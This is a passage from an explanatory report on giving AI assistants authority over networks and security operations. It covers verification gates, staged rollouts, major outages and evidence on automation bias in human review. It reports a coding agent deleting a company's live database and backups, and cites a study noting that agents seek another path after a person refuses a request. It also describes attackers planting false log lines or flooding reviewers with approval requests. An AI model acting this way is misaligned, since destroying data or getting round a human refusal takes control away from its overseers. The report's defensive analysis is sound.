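Repairs to software that stores data need particular care. Bilal and colleagues consider switching to a spare copy of a program generally low-risk when the program stores no data. Replaying logs, or changing which copy of a database is the primary, can put records out of order or lose them.

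The hardest mistakes to reverse are those that cut off the access needed to reverse them. Suppose the assistant finds strange logins on the firewall at a company's Leeds office and blocks all remote management traffic. The rule keeps out the intruder, but it also blocks the company's engineers and the vendor's cloud service, through which the assistant works. Deleting the rule would take seconds, but someone has to travel to Leeds to do it. The assistant can also lock out the engineers by disabling the only administrator account.

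Microsoft's customers had a similar problem in September 2020, when a faulty update stopped many of them from signing in to its cloud services. The dashboards where Microsoft was posting news of the repair required the same sign-in, according to ZDNet's *Microsoft's Azure AD authentication outage*.

One precaution is a timer that restores the firewall's old configuration ten minutes after it applies a new rule, unless an engineer confirms that everything works. The timer has to run on the firewall because the assistant may no longer be able to reach the firewall after the change. A second connection to the site, such as a mobile data link, also helps if engineers can use it without the company's normal sign-in.

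### Checks before a change takes effect

Bilal and colleagues describe a "verification wall" between proposing a change and executing it. The model can propose any change, but separate software controls which changes take effect.

The assistant should work through typed functions instead of an open command line. A typed function has a name, a fixed list of inputs and limits on what each may contain. For example, a function for isolating computers might accept one device from the inventory and a duration of up to four hours. On an open command line, the assistant could wipe the device or change a thousand others. Models had this kind of freedom in Shah's LogJack tests. Typed functions prevent actions that nobody intended to offer, but they still accept the wrong laptop if it is in the inventory.

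The next step is a policy check, for which the customer divides actions into low-risk ones with a tested rollback and high-risk ones, such as permanent configuration edits or broad policy changes. Bilal and colleagues argue that software should enforce this division as policy, rather than leaving it to instructions given to the model. A policy can also limit how many users one action may affect. The assistant's account should not have permission to edit these rules, because a mistaken change could remove them.

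The survey also proposes a risk score for a change $\Delta$:

$$\text{Risk}(\Delta) = \alpha\,\text{Blast}(\Delta) + \beta\,\text{Novelty}(\Delta) + \gamma\,(1 - \text{Coverage}(\Delta))$$

Blast estimates how much the change could affect, Novelty measures how far it differs from changes known to be safe, and Coverage measures how well existing tests exercise the settings the change touches. If none of a company's 300 network tests involves guest Wi-Fi, for example, Coverage for a guest Wi-Fi change is zero. The customer sets the weights $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$.

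A change passes the gate only if it satisfies the policy, passes network verification and scores below the limit for the assistant's level of authority. The formula is a proposal that still needs calibrating, but it usefully implies that an assistant should have less freedom where testing is limited.

A person may then have to approve the change. In the survey's design, the reviewer receives a package instead of a chat transcript. It contains the exact change, the conditions that must hold first, the check results, the rollout plan, the triggers and steps for reversal, and links to the supporting evidence. ITWeb describes a similar list of guardrails from a paper by the security training organisation SANS. The paper, sponsored by the firewall-management software seller AlgoSec, recommends a dry run that shows the modelled effect before the change is made. The section *Whether human review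 catches the errors* covers how often reviewers find mistakes in such material.

### What network verification can and cannot guarantee

Network verification software builds a model of the network from the devices' configurations and works out where traffic would go after a change. It can test whether one point can reach another, whether traffic passes through a required firewall, and whether any traffic goes round in a loop. It can also prove that two points stay separate. For the guest Wi-Fi and the door-access system in Leeds, that requirement is

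$$\text{Isolate}(\text{guest}, \text{doors}, c) \equiv \neg\,\text{Reach}(\text{guest}, \text{doors}, c)$$

where $c$ is a type of traffic. The firewall rule that let guests print, and also let them reach the doors, would fail this test.

The tool Batfish analyses a proposed network configuration before anyone deploys it. VeriFlow sits between a network's central controller and its devices, and blocks unsafe rules before they reach the devices.

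Checking only the final configuration is not enough, because devices don't all change at the same moment. An assistant that moves Leeds to a new internet circuit could remove the old route a minute before the new one works. The beginning and end are both correct, and the office is offline in between. Bilal and colleagues therefore require every intermediate state to pass:

$$\forall t \in [0, T] : \mathcal{I}(x_t) = 1$$

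Here $x_t$ is the network's state at time $t$ during the change, $T$ is the time the change finishes, and $\mathcal{I}$ equals 1 when all the required properties hold.

An ambiguous request can also get through verification. Suppose an engineer asks the assistant to give contractors access to the file server and block them from finance systems, but one server holds both kinds of file. The assistant could put either the "allow" rule or the "block" rule first. If the written policy doesn't mention contractors, both versions pass every check, but one exposes the finance files. Under the survey's rule, the assistant must ask which change the engineer wants when two pass the checks but would send traffic differently. Customers can easily test whether an assistant does this before they buy it.

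A verifier can guarantee only that a change satisfies the written rules in the verifier's model of the network. Bilal and colleagues list four remaining risks: conditions missing from the model, outdated evidence, faults in the checking software, and devices that fail to apply the change properly.

A network failure in November 2026 shows how much can be missing from a model. L3Harris, a contractor, was installing a router for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in El Dorado, Arkansas. FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says* reports the preliminary account that the FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, gave to Congress. The technician didn't know that the main fibre-optic line had a fault, which prevented the router from configuring itself. He forced the installation through, and the router flooded the network with messages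 over a backup copper line.

Radar and communications became unreliable at 17 air traffic control centres, and the FAA stopped departures across the country. Software that checked the router's configuration file would not have detected a damaged cable. L3Harris instead blames an incompatibility between two types of router, and a model could easily leave that out too. Bedford acknowledged "a dormant vulnerability" in the network's design, according to WSVN's *FAA leader explains how faulty technology in Arkansas disrupted air traffic*.

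### What staged rollout saves

Because some wrong changes will pass every check, it matters how many sites receive them at once. Take an invented retailer with 1,000 shops, whose assistant makes 500 changes a month. Of these, 1% are wrong, and the gates stop 90% of the wrong ones. That leaves 0.5 a month, or one every two months. If each change goes to every shop at once and a wrong one takes each shop offline, the average number of shop outages a month is

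$$500 \times 0.01 \times 0.1 \times 1{,}000 = 500$$

Now suppose the retailer tries each change on 20 shops first and catches 80% of the faults there. The average becomes

$$0.5 \times (0.8 \times 20 + 0.2 \times 1{,}000) = 108$$

Only 8 of these outages come from faults that the trial catches, and the other 100 come from faults that it misses. The retailer would therefore prevent far more outages by making the trial catch more faults than by making it smaller.

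| Plan | Shop outages a month |
|---|---|
| Every shop at once | 500 |
| 5 shops first, 80% of faults caught | 102 |
| 20 shops first, 80% caught | 108 |
| 20 shops first, 95% caught | 34.5 |
| 20 shops, then 200, 80% caught at each stage | 44 |
| Every shop at once, but gates stop 98% of wrong changes | 100 |

A trial on five shops would probably catch fewer faults than one on 20, so the second row makes the five-shop trial look better than it should. In the fifth row, the larger group is assumed to catch 80% of the faults the smaller one missed. That is optimistic, because a fault that doesn't appear in 20 shops may need conditions that don't occur in 200 either.

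Such a fault caused a worldwide outage of Outlook, Teams and other Microsoft services in November 2026. Microsoft had changed its network gateway servers, which handle incoming traffic. ABP Live's *Microsoft Reveals What Triggered 20-Hour Outlook, Teams, Microsoft 365 Outage* (2026) reports that Microsoft introduced the change gradually over several weeks from July, and that it ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble. The defect appeared only under certain loads, mostly on newer machines with more processor cores, while Microsoft's labs had tested mainly on less powerful ones.

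Trial sites should include the newest equipment and the busiest site, even though a failure there would be more disruptive. The trial should also last long enough to cover a normal busy period. If an assistant makes a change on Sunday night and extends it to every shop an hour later, the change has not been tested under normal load.

Configuration changes need this treatment as much as new software does. *The Nov. 18 Cloudflare Outage* (Hicks, 2025) describes how a single configuration change appeared to trigger a major outage at Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects websites. An assistant may be able to make such a change with one function call.

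The software that manages the rollout can fail as well. In the 2020 sign-in outage, Microsoft meant to send an update to an internal test group with no customer data. The update would normally have passed through four more groups over several days, but because of a defect, the rollout system sent it to all the groups at once. Between the start of the outage and the first repairs, 17% of sign-in attempts in the Americas succeeded, according to MSPoweruser's *Microsoft posts root cause analysis* (2020).

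### Reversing a change, and knowing when to stop

In 2020, Microsoft's engineers noticed a problem within five minutes, but the automatic rollback failed because the defect had corrupted the necessary records. Staff had to restore the settings by hand, and most customers waited about three hours in total. An assistant that stores its record of past changes in the system it is changing could similarly lose the ability to undo them.

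Older changes are also harder to reverse. In the 2026 outage, Microsoft couldn't quickly undo a months-old change with its usual methods, according to Business Standard's *Over 80% of servers were down at peak of global outage*. When servers came back, they immediately received all the waiting traffic and failed again. El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026) reports that engineers had to take each server out of service, restart it, apply the fix, restart it again and return it to use. A customer whose assistant has made hundreds of changes since July may also find that later changes depend on the faulty one.

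Customers should ask a vendor to demonstrate a reversal, including one where the site loses its connection halfway through. Bilal and colleagues suggest testing with both a harmful and a healthy change. A system that reverses every change would pass a test with only harmful ones but would be useless in practice.

Limits on steps and time stop an assistant that is making no progress. The survey writes them as a budget:

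$$B = (B^{\text{tool}}, B^{\text{tok}}, B^{\text{time}}, B^{\text{risk}})$$

The assistant operates under limits on function calls, the amount of text the model processes, time, and the probability of a change that breaks the rules. When it reaches a limit, it must hand over to a person or reverse what it has done. It should do the same when evidence is missing, a gate fails or readings repeatedly contradict each other.

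Ordinary software has to enforce these limits and count every round, because the survey's procedure may never end if the model can keep producing empty or repeated plans without using up the budget. Stopping halfway through a change is also risky, so the budget needs to leave time to reverse it.

People break such rules too. The technician in El Dorado tried to install the router on 21 October, failed and suspended the work. On his second visit, he forced the installation through. A limit on failed attempts, like Juniper's limit of three for port resets, would have made an assistant in his position stop and ask for help.

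### Evidence thins as authority grows

Each of these safeguards is well established on its own, but Bilal and colleagues found much less evidence that they work together around a language model. Only 28 of the survey's sources tested a language model, or part of a system built on one, directly on operational work. Those sources include 13 operational systems, and the table shows where researchers tested them.

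| Level of authority | Systems | Where researchers tested them |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot: reads and summarises | 1 | In production |
| Analyst: investigates and diagnoses | 7 | 5 in production, 1 in a controlled setting, 1 as an early live prototype |
| Planner-executor: drafts changes and may apply some | 5 | 1 in an operational case, 4 in controlled settings |
| Closed-loop: repairs continuously without approval | 0 | None |

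Evidence from real operations becomes scarce once an assistant can make changes that break things. Even the tests of systems that carried out changes were narrow. Cao and colleagues gave a GPT-4 agent 150 Linux administration tasks in a sandbox, an isolated environment where mistakes can't affect real systems. Sarda and colleagues had a model write and run repair scripts for faults in a small application. Both studies show that a model can carry out a repair, but not what happens when it makes a wrong one on a busy network.

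None of the five planner-executors had an independently assessed way to reverse its changes, the safeguard customers will need most when other safeguards fail.

Thirteen systems are a small sample, and no second person independently repeated the researchers' screening and classification of sources. The researchers don't claim that the safeguards fail. A vendor could provide much of the missing evidence by publishing how many changes its assistant made, how many the gates rejected, how many changes staff reversed and how long each reversal took.

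### Incidents, and what caused them

Reports of real incidents tend to mix three kinds of failure: assistants inside network and security products, coding agents that customers gave access to live systems, and faulty updates with no AI involved. The clearest cases involving product assistants described so far, in ServiceNow's Now Assist and Google's Gemini Cloud Assist, were researchers' demonstrations. The incidents below involve coding agents or faulty updates, so we can't tell from them how often vendors' own assistants cause outages.

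In nine seconds, an AI coding agent deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, a company that provides software for car rental firms. ITPro's *Agent 009… the nine-second warning*, a column by an executive at Commvault, which sells backup software, recounts the incident. No attacker seems to have been involved, and the agent was working on a task it had been given.

When asked afterwards for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had "guessed instead of verifying". This isn't strong evidence of the cause, because a model explaining its actions after the event may produce whatever sounds fitting. It matters more that one agent could delete both the data and the means of recovering it. A company can prevent that by keeping backups under credentials that no assistant has.

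On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent a faulty file to its security software on Windows computers, and by Microsoft's estimate about 8.5 million of them crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the crashed computers by hand. A bug in the company's checking software had let the file through, and CrowdStrike did not release files of that type in stages. No AI assistant was involved, but the outage is good evidence of the damage an unstaged change to a security product can do, whether a person or an assistant makes it.

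People can easily blame AI for outages without evidence, as the failures of November 2026 show. In six days, failures hit Microsoft 365, the FAA, the HR software company Workday, JPMorgan Chase, United Airlines and a classified network at the US National Security Agency, according to Gulf News' *First emails, then flights and banks*. Many people suspected a common cause.

| Outage | Stated cause | Stated role of AI |
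|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365, 12 November | A hidden defect from July, extra traffic and reduced capacity | None |
| FAA, 13 November | A router installed on a faulty line (preliminary) | No evidence of any |
| JPMorgan Chase, 16 November | A bug in software on its own hardware | None mentioned |
| NSA, 17 November | Routine maintenance | AI had helped find the flaw that a patch was meant to fix |

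IBTimes UK's *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?* (2026) reports that Microsoft and the FAA both directly addressed the suspicion that AI was involved. Bedford said there was "zero evidence of anything AI-related". According to Mother Jones, the NSA's outage is the only one that officials have publicly linked to AI. That link is indirect and very different from an assistant making a wrong change, because AI helped discover a vulnerability and the agency was applying the patch.

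The number of outages was not unusual either. Rob Karas of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) said his team had compared that week with the previous 52. MeriTalk (2026) reported him as saying that outages were "up a little bit" but "roughly the same" across the internet. He gave no counts, and a count would not show that some failures, such as a four-hour halt to US flights, were more serious than others. Still, his comparison suggests that an ordinary week looked extraordinary because several of the victims were famous.

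The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, told Congress there was "no indication that these events are related", according to Information Age's *NSA outage raises questions over global IT failures*. Chris Krebs, a former head of CISA, also saw no evidence of a shared faulty patch, but he told WGCU's *What's going on with all the tech outages?* (2026) that the failures were probably linked by AI tools finding flaws faster than staff can safely install the fixes. His theory is plausible for the NSA, but less so for Microsoft, whose defect dated from July, and the FAA, which was replacing old copper lines.

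Stated causes can also change. Microsoft first said that nearly 14% of its gateway capacity was offline because of an unrelated problem the day before. Its later report blamed routine work on a new version, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Issues 'Code Red' After Historic Outlook and Teams Outage*. In the FAA case, the parties still disagree about the cause. MeriTalk's *Duffy Seeks Probe of FAA Contractor After Nationwide Ground Stop* quotes the transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, as calling it "our vendor's error", and he has asked the department's inspector general to investigate.

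The FAA's routers came from Juniper, the maker of Marvis. The Vanguard USA's *FAA Traces Nationwide Ground Stop to New Routers* (2026) reports HPE's statement that the routers "did not fail". The brand alone is no reason to suspect that Marvis was involved. An investigator would need a record showing that an assistant made the change before blaming it (see *Recording what the assistant does and noticing when it changes or fails*).

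### When waiting does more harm

Waiting for approval also gives an attack time to spread. Suppose an intruder controls one laptop and the number of compromised computers doubles every ten minutes. There are 8 after half an hour and 64 after an hour. A product that isolates the first laptop within a minute would prevent nearly all of this spread.

Evidence on real response times is patchy. ITWeb reports that attackers can now hand access to another criminal in seconds, but does not describe how this was measured. It also cites a SANS survey in which 79% of SOCs operated around the clock. Automatic isolation would make the biggest difference at the other 21%, where an overnight alert may well wait for the day shift.

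Repairs can be slow even at the largest companies. A Microsoft executive wrote that one urgent fix, separate from the November outage, took five to six days to reach every region. Microsoft now wants urgent security fixes to take an hour from detection to safe global deployment. According to The Daily Jagran's *Tech Outages Spark 'Vulncalypse' Warnings Over Rapid AI Adoption*, the journalist Nicole Perlroth has claimed, without citing a source, that attackers now exploit flaws on average seven days before a fix exists. If that is even roughly right, faster patching won't be enough, and customers will need quick temporary measures such as isolation.

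Automatic action can also limit an outage or spread it. Microsoft's systems routinely move users away from failing servers, which usually prevents interruptions. Teams recovered early in November because it could move to another gateway, but Exchange Online, the email service, could not. The same rerouting also sent traffic from failed servers to healthy ones until those failed too. A separate barrier that should have contained the damage didn't work, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026), and Microsoft now plans smaller failure zones.

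Whether to isolate a computer automatically depends on how likely the alert is to be real and on the cost of each mistake. If $p$ is the probability that the alert is real, $D$ the cost of a delayed response to a real attack and $W$ the cost of isolating a healthy computer, automatic isolation is worthwhile when

$$pD > (1-p)W$$

In the invented SOC from the section on wrong answers, 19 of 219 escalations a day were real. Automatic isolation would make sense there only if delaying a needed isolation did more than about 10.5 times as much harm as a wrong isolation. That is easily true for an ordinary laptop, where a wrong isolation loses the owner an hour's work, but it may not be true for the server that runs the warehouse. For a type of alert that is real half the time, the delay need only do as much harm as the wrong isolation.

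The calculation treats each mistake as separate, but an attacker could plant misleading telemetry that makes healthy computers look infected. The assistant would then isolate those computers, shutting down the company. A cap of, say, five automatic isolations an hour would limit the damage, but it would also slow the response to a real attack that spreads quickly. An analyst could raise the cap once it is reached.

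A customer can let the assistant take some actions on its own and require approval for others. Isolating one laptop for an hour is suitable for automatic action because the harm is small, visible and easy to reverse, and the isolation can expire unless someone renews it. A routing change for thirty offices should wait for a person's approval, even during an attack, because it affects everyone at once and may cut off the engineers who would have to fix it.

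## Whether human review catches the errors

Human approval protects a network only if the reviewer would reject a bad change. The reviewer needs time to study the request, evidence from a source other than the assistant, the skill to judge the change, and the freedom to refuse it. Suppose the assistant proposes a routing change for the Leeds office at 3 a.m. An engineer with forty other requests waiting has no time to study it, and one who sees only the assistant's explanation can't check that explanation independently. A trainee may lack the skill to judge the change, and an engineer whose manager wants the office back online immediately may not feel free to refuse.

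Human review also fails to prevent an error if the assistant works around a refusal. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, notes that agents are designed to look for another path after a person denies a request. For example, an engineer might refuse a routing change, and the assistant might then get the same effect by editing a firewall rule.

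### Microsoft's trials of Security Copilot

Microsoft has tested Security Copilot in several randomised trials. *Randomized Controlled Trial for Copilot for Security* (Edelman, Bono and colleagues, 2024) tested novices and professionals on two simulated attacks. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators* (Bono and Xu, 2024) tested freelancers, about half of whom had a year or less of experience managing devices. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent* (Bono, Cheng and Lozano, 2025) tested the agent that drafts changes to access policy.

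| Trial | Participants | Tasks | Accuracy with the assistant | Time with the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edelman and colleagues | 149 security novices | Analyse scripts, answer questions about an incident, choose a response | 35% higher | 26% less |
| Edelman and colleagues | 147 security professionals | The same | 7% higher | 23% less |
| Bono and Xu | 181 IT administrators | Troubleshoot sign-ins and devices, explain policies | 35% higher | 30% less |
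| Bono and colleagues | 162 identity administrators | Merge policies, find gaps, plan rollouts | 48% higher | 43% less |

Microsoft's *Speed, Accuracy and Sentiment* described the results for the 147 professionals as "astounding". Their accuracy rose by 7%, but they took 26% longer to choose a response. Edelman and colleagues suggest that they took longer because Copilot often needed more than 20 seconds to open.

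Participants in the first two trials also wrote free-text answers, and the assistant helped much more with these. Professionals with Copilot included 49% more of the key facts in their incident summaries. But a language model graded the summaries by counting those facts, and the researchers didn't ask it to look for unsupported claims, so a summary with an invented detail could score as well as an accurate one.

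Users also misjudged how much the assistant helped. Novices thought it had saved them 38 minutes on average, but the group without it took only 5 minutes longer, partly because many in that group gave up.

*Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (2024), a Microsoft study of real operations, reports that organisations using Copilot resolved incidents 30% faster than a control group in the third month, with no significant difference in the first two. Like the savings vendors cite, this figure measures speed and not mistakes.

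### When the assistant's verdict is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite contrary evidence. Researchers can measure it only in cases where the machine is wrong. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, created such cases for 167 security analysts from outside Microsoft.

Each analyst judged 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported. One group of 52 analysts worked without the agent, and another of 56 saw its verdicts and explanations. A third group received the emails in the agent's order without knowing that an agent was involved. The agent had judged all the original emails correctly, so Bono reversed some verdicts and attached explanations that fitted the emails. Each analyst's queue included one phishing email labelled harmless and one harmless email labelled phishing.

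| Email and the agent's verdict | Analysts wrong, seeing the verdict | Analysts wrong, without the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing, labelled phishing | 12% | 18% |
| Phishing, labelled harmless | 46% | 17% |
| Harmless, labelled harmless | 14% | 35% |
| Harmless, labelled phishing | 54% | 48% |

Only the two middle rows show statistically significant differences. Analysts who saw a wrong "harmless" verdict missed the attack nearly three times as often as those working alone. This happened even though Bono had told them that about 5% of "harmless" verdicts were wrong, and they earned four times as much credit for catching a phishing email as for clearing a harmless one.

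Each analyst saw only one phishing email labelled harmless, so the comparison uses about 108 judgements. The agent had originally classified these emails as phishing, and the phishing emails it actually misses may be harder for people to detect too.

Bono concludes that analysts gain little from checking emails the agent labels harmless, because they usually agree with the label. The product closes those emails automatically, which accounts for 83% of the trial's headline gain, a 6.5-fold rise in phishing emails found per minute of analyst time. But when the agent wrongly labeled attacks harmless, analysts who saw the label still caught 54% of them, and they have no chance to do so when the agent closes the email without review.

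Bono reports that in Microsoft's internal tests before general release, the agent's recall, the share of phishing emails it recognises, was close to 80%. As a rough estimate, the table applies the trial's error rates above to 100 phishing emails, assuming the agent labels 20 of them harmless.

| Arrangement | Phishing emails caught |
|---|---|
| The agent closes "harmless" emails, and analysts check the rest | 70 |
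| Analysts check every email and see every verdict | 81 |
| Analysts check every email without the agent | 82 |
| Analysts check every email but don't see "harmless" verdicts | 87 |

The last row is untested, and it holds only if analysts can't guess the verdict from the fact that it isn't shown. If about 12% of reported emails are phishing, as in Microsoft's sample, and each check takes the trial's average of 50 seconds, analysts checking the "harmless" emails would spend about an hour for each extra phishing email they caught. Some customers will reasonably decide not to spend that time, but they are then accepting missed attacks, and a vendor should tell them how many to expect.

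### Studies outside Microsoft

Experiments on other tasks also find automation bias, but its size varies a lot. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelling data were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) estimates, using a statistical model, that on easy identification tasks the general public followed wrong AI advice 18.2% of the time and cadets at the US military academy did so 8.3% of the time.

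Professionals may do better. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. The evidence was much weaker, or absent, when experts did tasks from their own jobs. Many of the other participants were online workers with little reason to be careful. Bono's result is hard to dismiss on these grounds, because professional analysts did a familiar task and earned more for accuracy. But they also earned more for speed, which may have discouraged them from checking.

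Researchers at the University of South Florida and Cyber Florida built an assistant for a university security operations center. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) examines 108 tickets that six analysts processed with it. The analysts did not approve everything the assistant produced. They reused at least part of its text in 91% of their final reports, but kept its verdict in only 67% and its recommended action in 69%.

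Analysts also caught real mistakes. In one ticket, the assistant treated malware named in an alert's background documentation as though it were on the computer under investigation. In another, it named a suspicious web address that appeared in neither the alert nor any search result. The analyst discovered this by asking where the address had come from.

In nearly all the disagreements, though, the analysts favored less action than the assistant did. They removed the recommended action from 34 tickets and never added or strengthened one. The published counts also imply that they closed as benign all 38 tickets the assistant had called benign. Those verdicts may all have been right, since most alerts are harmless and the analysts chose which tickets to give the assistant. But nobody independently checked them, so the study can't show whether analysts would notice an attack that the assistant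 had dismissed.

The analysts deleted the assistant's stated uncertainty from 26 reports. Often they had context that the assistant lacked. Fifteen of the alerts that the assistant labelled uncertain and the analysts closed as benign came from one rule about a tunnelling service that university students commonly use. But someone reading such a report later would not learn that the evidence alone was inconclusive.

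*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) reports that SOC staff ranked over-reliance on these tools as a greater risk than invented answers. It recommends trials that compare senior and junior analysts under time pressure. Similar trials are needed with network engineers, because the studies with planted errors described here tested phishing and general tasks rather than routing changes or firewall rules.

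### Why some errors are hard to see

An analyst can check a label more easily than a summary. If the assistant marks a login as harmless, the analyst can open the record of that login and decide. A summary can mislead by leaving out something important, even if every sentence in it is true. Suppose the assistant reduces 400 log lines to five sentences. The analyst can check those sentences against the lines they cite in a few minutes. But to find out whether the summary omits a successful login from an unknown country, the analyst has to search the other lines, which is the work the summary was meant to save.

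Kramer, Rosique and colleagues, most of them researchers at Google, studied incident summaries with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents in *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response*. According to Banstola and colleagues, the fully automatic summaries often left out critical details or introduced errors, while summaries that analysts wrote with the model's help took less effort and were more consistent. People also leave out important facts. In Microsoft's first trial, professionals without Copilot included fewer than 5 of the 15 facts that experts considered essential, and those with it included about 7.

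Reviewers and assistants can also make the same mistake. The chance that both miss an attack is

$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(\text{assistant misses}) \times P(\text{reviewer misses} \mid \text{assistant misses})$$

If the assistant misses 20% of attacks and the reviewer misses 17% of those, 3.4% of all attacks get past both. If the reviewer instead misses 46%, as analysts who saw the wrong verdict did, 9.2% get past both. If the reviewer always makes the same mistake as the assistant, 20% get past both, the same as with no reviewer.

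Human review can miss an error when an attacker has planted false information in the records the assistant reads. For example, the assistant might repeat a planted explanation for an outage and link to the log line it came from. An engineer who follows the link will find the line and may approve the recommended update, not knowing that the attacker wrote it. Any true details the assistant adds would make the explanation more convincing. A useful check needs evidence the attacker couldn't write, such as the blamed component's own error counters or the vendor's published advisories.

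Adding a second model as reviewer has a similar weakness. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) reports that missed attacks were strongly associated with failing to retrieve all the evidence, and that a model reviewing its conclusion in the same context could introduce new errors. The researchers' system reviews the conclusion in a separate context and requires stronger evidence before it closes an alert. On their benchmark, it cut the share of attacks missed from 40.4% to 3.1%. They still recommend human review for high-impact decisions.

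### Seconds per decision

An analyst who has $h$ hours for approvals and receives $n$ requests can spend an average of

$$t = \frac{3600\,h}{n}$$

seconds on each. The table assumes an eight-hour shift with two hours taken up by breaks, handovers and other work.

| Requests per shift | Time for each |
|---|---|
| 40 | 9 minutes |
| 120 | 3 minutes |
| 400 | 54 seconds |
| 1,200 | 18 seconds |

The three busiest analysts in Banstola and colleagues' study took a median of about 8, 10 and 21 minutes to close a ticket with the assistant's help, including interruptions. At that pace, one person can properly investigate only about 40 requests in a shift. With 400, an analyst would have about as much time for each request as the analysts in Bono's trial, who missed nearly half of the attacks labelled harmless.

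The hypothetical SOC described earlier receives 10,000 alerts a day, and its assistant escalates 219 of them. With one analyst on each of three shifts, the analysts would have just under five minutes for each escalation. If they also had to approve every alert the assistant closed, they would have about 6.5 seconds per alert.

People stop reading approval requests when they get too many. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and damaged files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, users had let the agent act without asking because they would otherwise have faced hundreds of prompts per session. The sample included only reports of problems, so it doesn't show how often automatic approval leads to them.

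Staff need both enough time to check a request and a reason to check it, because more time alone doesn't guarantee better decisions. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites a review of research in aviation, medicine and the military, which found that people skip independent checks more often when their attention is overloaded. But *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology, describes the evidence on time pressure as inconsistent and possibly dependent on the task.

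An attacker may be able to overload reviewers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes work at Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to cause approval fatigue, in which people get used to approval prompts and accept them without scrutiny. An attacker who can write to a company's logs might cause the assistant to make 200 reasonable requests to block an address before the one the attacker wants approved.

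### Remedies

Reviewers can check an answer much faster if the screen shows the original records. At first, the university analysts distrusted the assistant's written reports of its search results, even when the reports were correct. Banstola and colleagues then added screenshots of the pages that the searches returned. The text-only model could not have produced these images itself. Analysts completed three tickets with the assistant in the month before this change and 105 in the two months after it. They kept at least some of the screenshots in 90% of those 105 tickets.

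This is good evidence that source records make people willing to use an assistant, but not that the records help them catch more errors. A screenshot proves that a search returned a result, but the assistant may have run the wrong search or the log may be tainted. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises some research in which explanations increased over-reliance, and other research in which they reduced it because checking the answer was easy compared with solving the problem alone. A link to the exact log line may therefore help more than a long explanation.

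When an assistant proposes a change, the approval screen should show the effect as well as the command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found that uninformative permission prompts contributed to 31 reports. One asked for permission to run a setup script, which looked routine, but the script could contain anything. An engineer can judge "restarts 14 access points in Leeds and disconnects about 300 people" much better than a line of code.

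*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists another existing design, in which the engineer approves a whole plan at once. The engineer gets fewer prompts but may approve a step before the assistant has worked out its details. A customer can ask for a second approval of the exact change, as one coding agent in that survey does.

Another remedy is to ask for the analyst's view before showing the assistant's. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that this reduces over-reliance, and the results of Bono's unaided group suggest how large the benefit could be. However, analysts then have to do the investigation that the assistant was meant to spare them. A customer could use this method only for a random sample of closed alerts and for actions that affect many people.

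Planting errors in an assistant's proposals shows whether reviewers are paying attention. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends giving reviewers proposals that contain material mistakes and using software to block the test actions before they take effect. It also recommends recording how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject proposals. A rejection rate of 1% may mean that the assistant makes few mistakes or that reviewers are not reading the proposals, and planted errors help to distinguish the two.

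A customer that tests its reviewers with planted errors needs a fair number of them. If a team catches 16 of 20, the estimate is 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to 94%. The errors should also resemble the assistant's real mistakes, including attacks labelled harmless and summaries with a missing fact, because a test with only absurd proposals would make reviewers look better than they are.

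When staff approve only important actions, they have more time to review each one. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a design in which software blocks forbidden actions, allows low-risk ones and sends the rest to a person. The software sorts actions by how easily staff can reverse them and how much damage they could do. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Microsoft likewise argued in a response to a US government consultation that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to reviewers.

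Fewer approval requests are probably better for most customers than hundreds that nobody reads. But an action wrongly classed as not needing approval gets no review at all, and closing an alert can look like a minor, reversible step. If the assistant escalates only when it is uncertain, its confident errors also go unreviewed. Staff should therefore regularly check a sample of the actions that didn't need approval.

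Customers can also protect reviewers' freedom to reject the assistant's output. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends choosing reviewers who don't benefit from the output they approve. For example, an engineer whose bonus depends on closing outages quickly shouldn't be the only person approving the assistant's repairs. The paper also suggests tracking how often reviewers disagree with the agent, since a falling rate may mean they have stopped questioning it.

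### Loss of skill, and tired analysts

Junior analysts learn to recognise attacks partly by working through routine alerts, which are the easiest work to give an AI assistant. The evidence that handing over this work weakens their skills is mostly indirect. *Trusting the Tool* cites a study of office work in which people with fluent AI help felt they understood the material well but learned the least.

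In Bono's trial, analysts with less than a year's experience caught more phishing emails than their seniors, by 8 to 9 percentage points. Bono thinks this is because juniors spend more of their working day on phishing reports. If so, the skill depends on recent practice, and an agent that takes over this work could weaken it in experienced staff as well as new ones.

The university SOC employed mostly students, and part of its purpose was to train them. Its managers gave the assistant only to more experienced analysts, all of whom had worked there for at least six months. By the end of the study, one analyst told the researchers, "I don't work tickets without the Companion," and also said that the assistant left more time to investigate in depth. This analyst relied on the assistant, but only a test without it could show whether the analyst's skills had declined.

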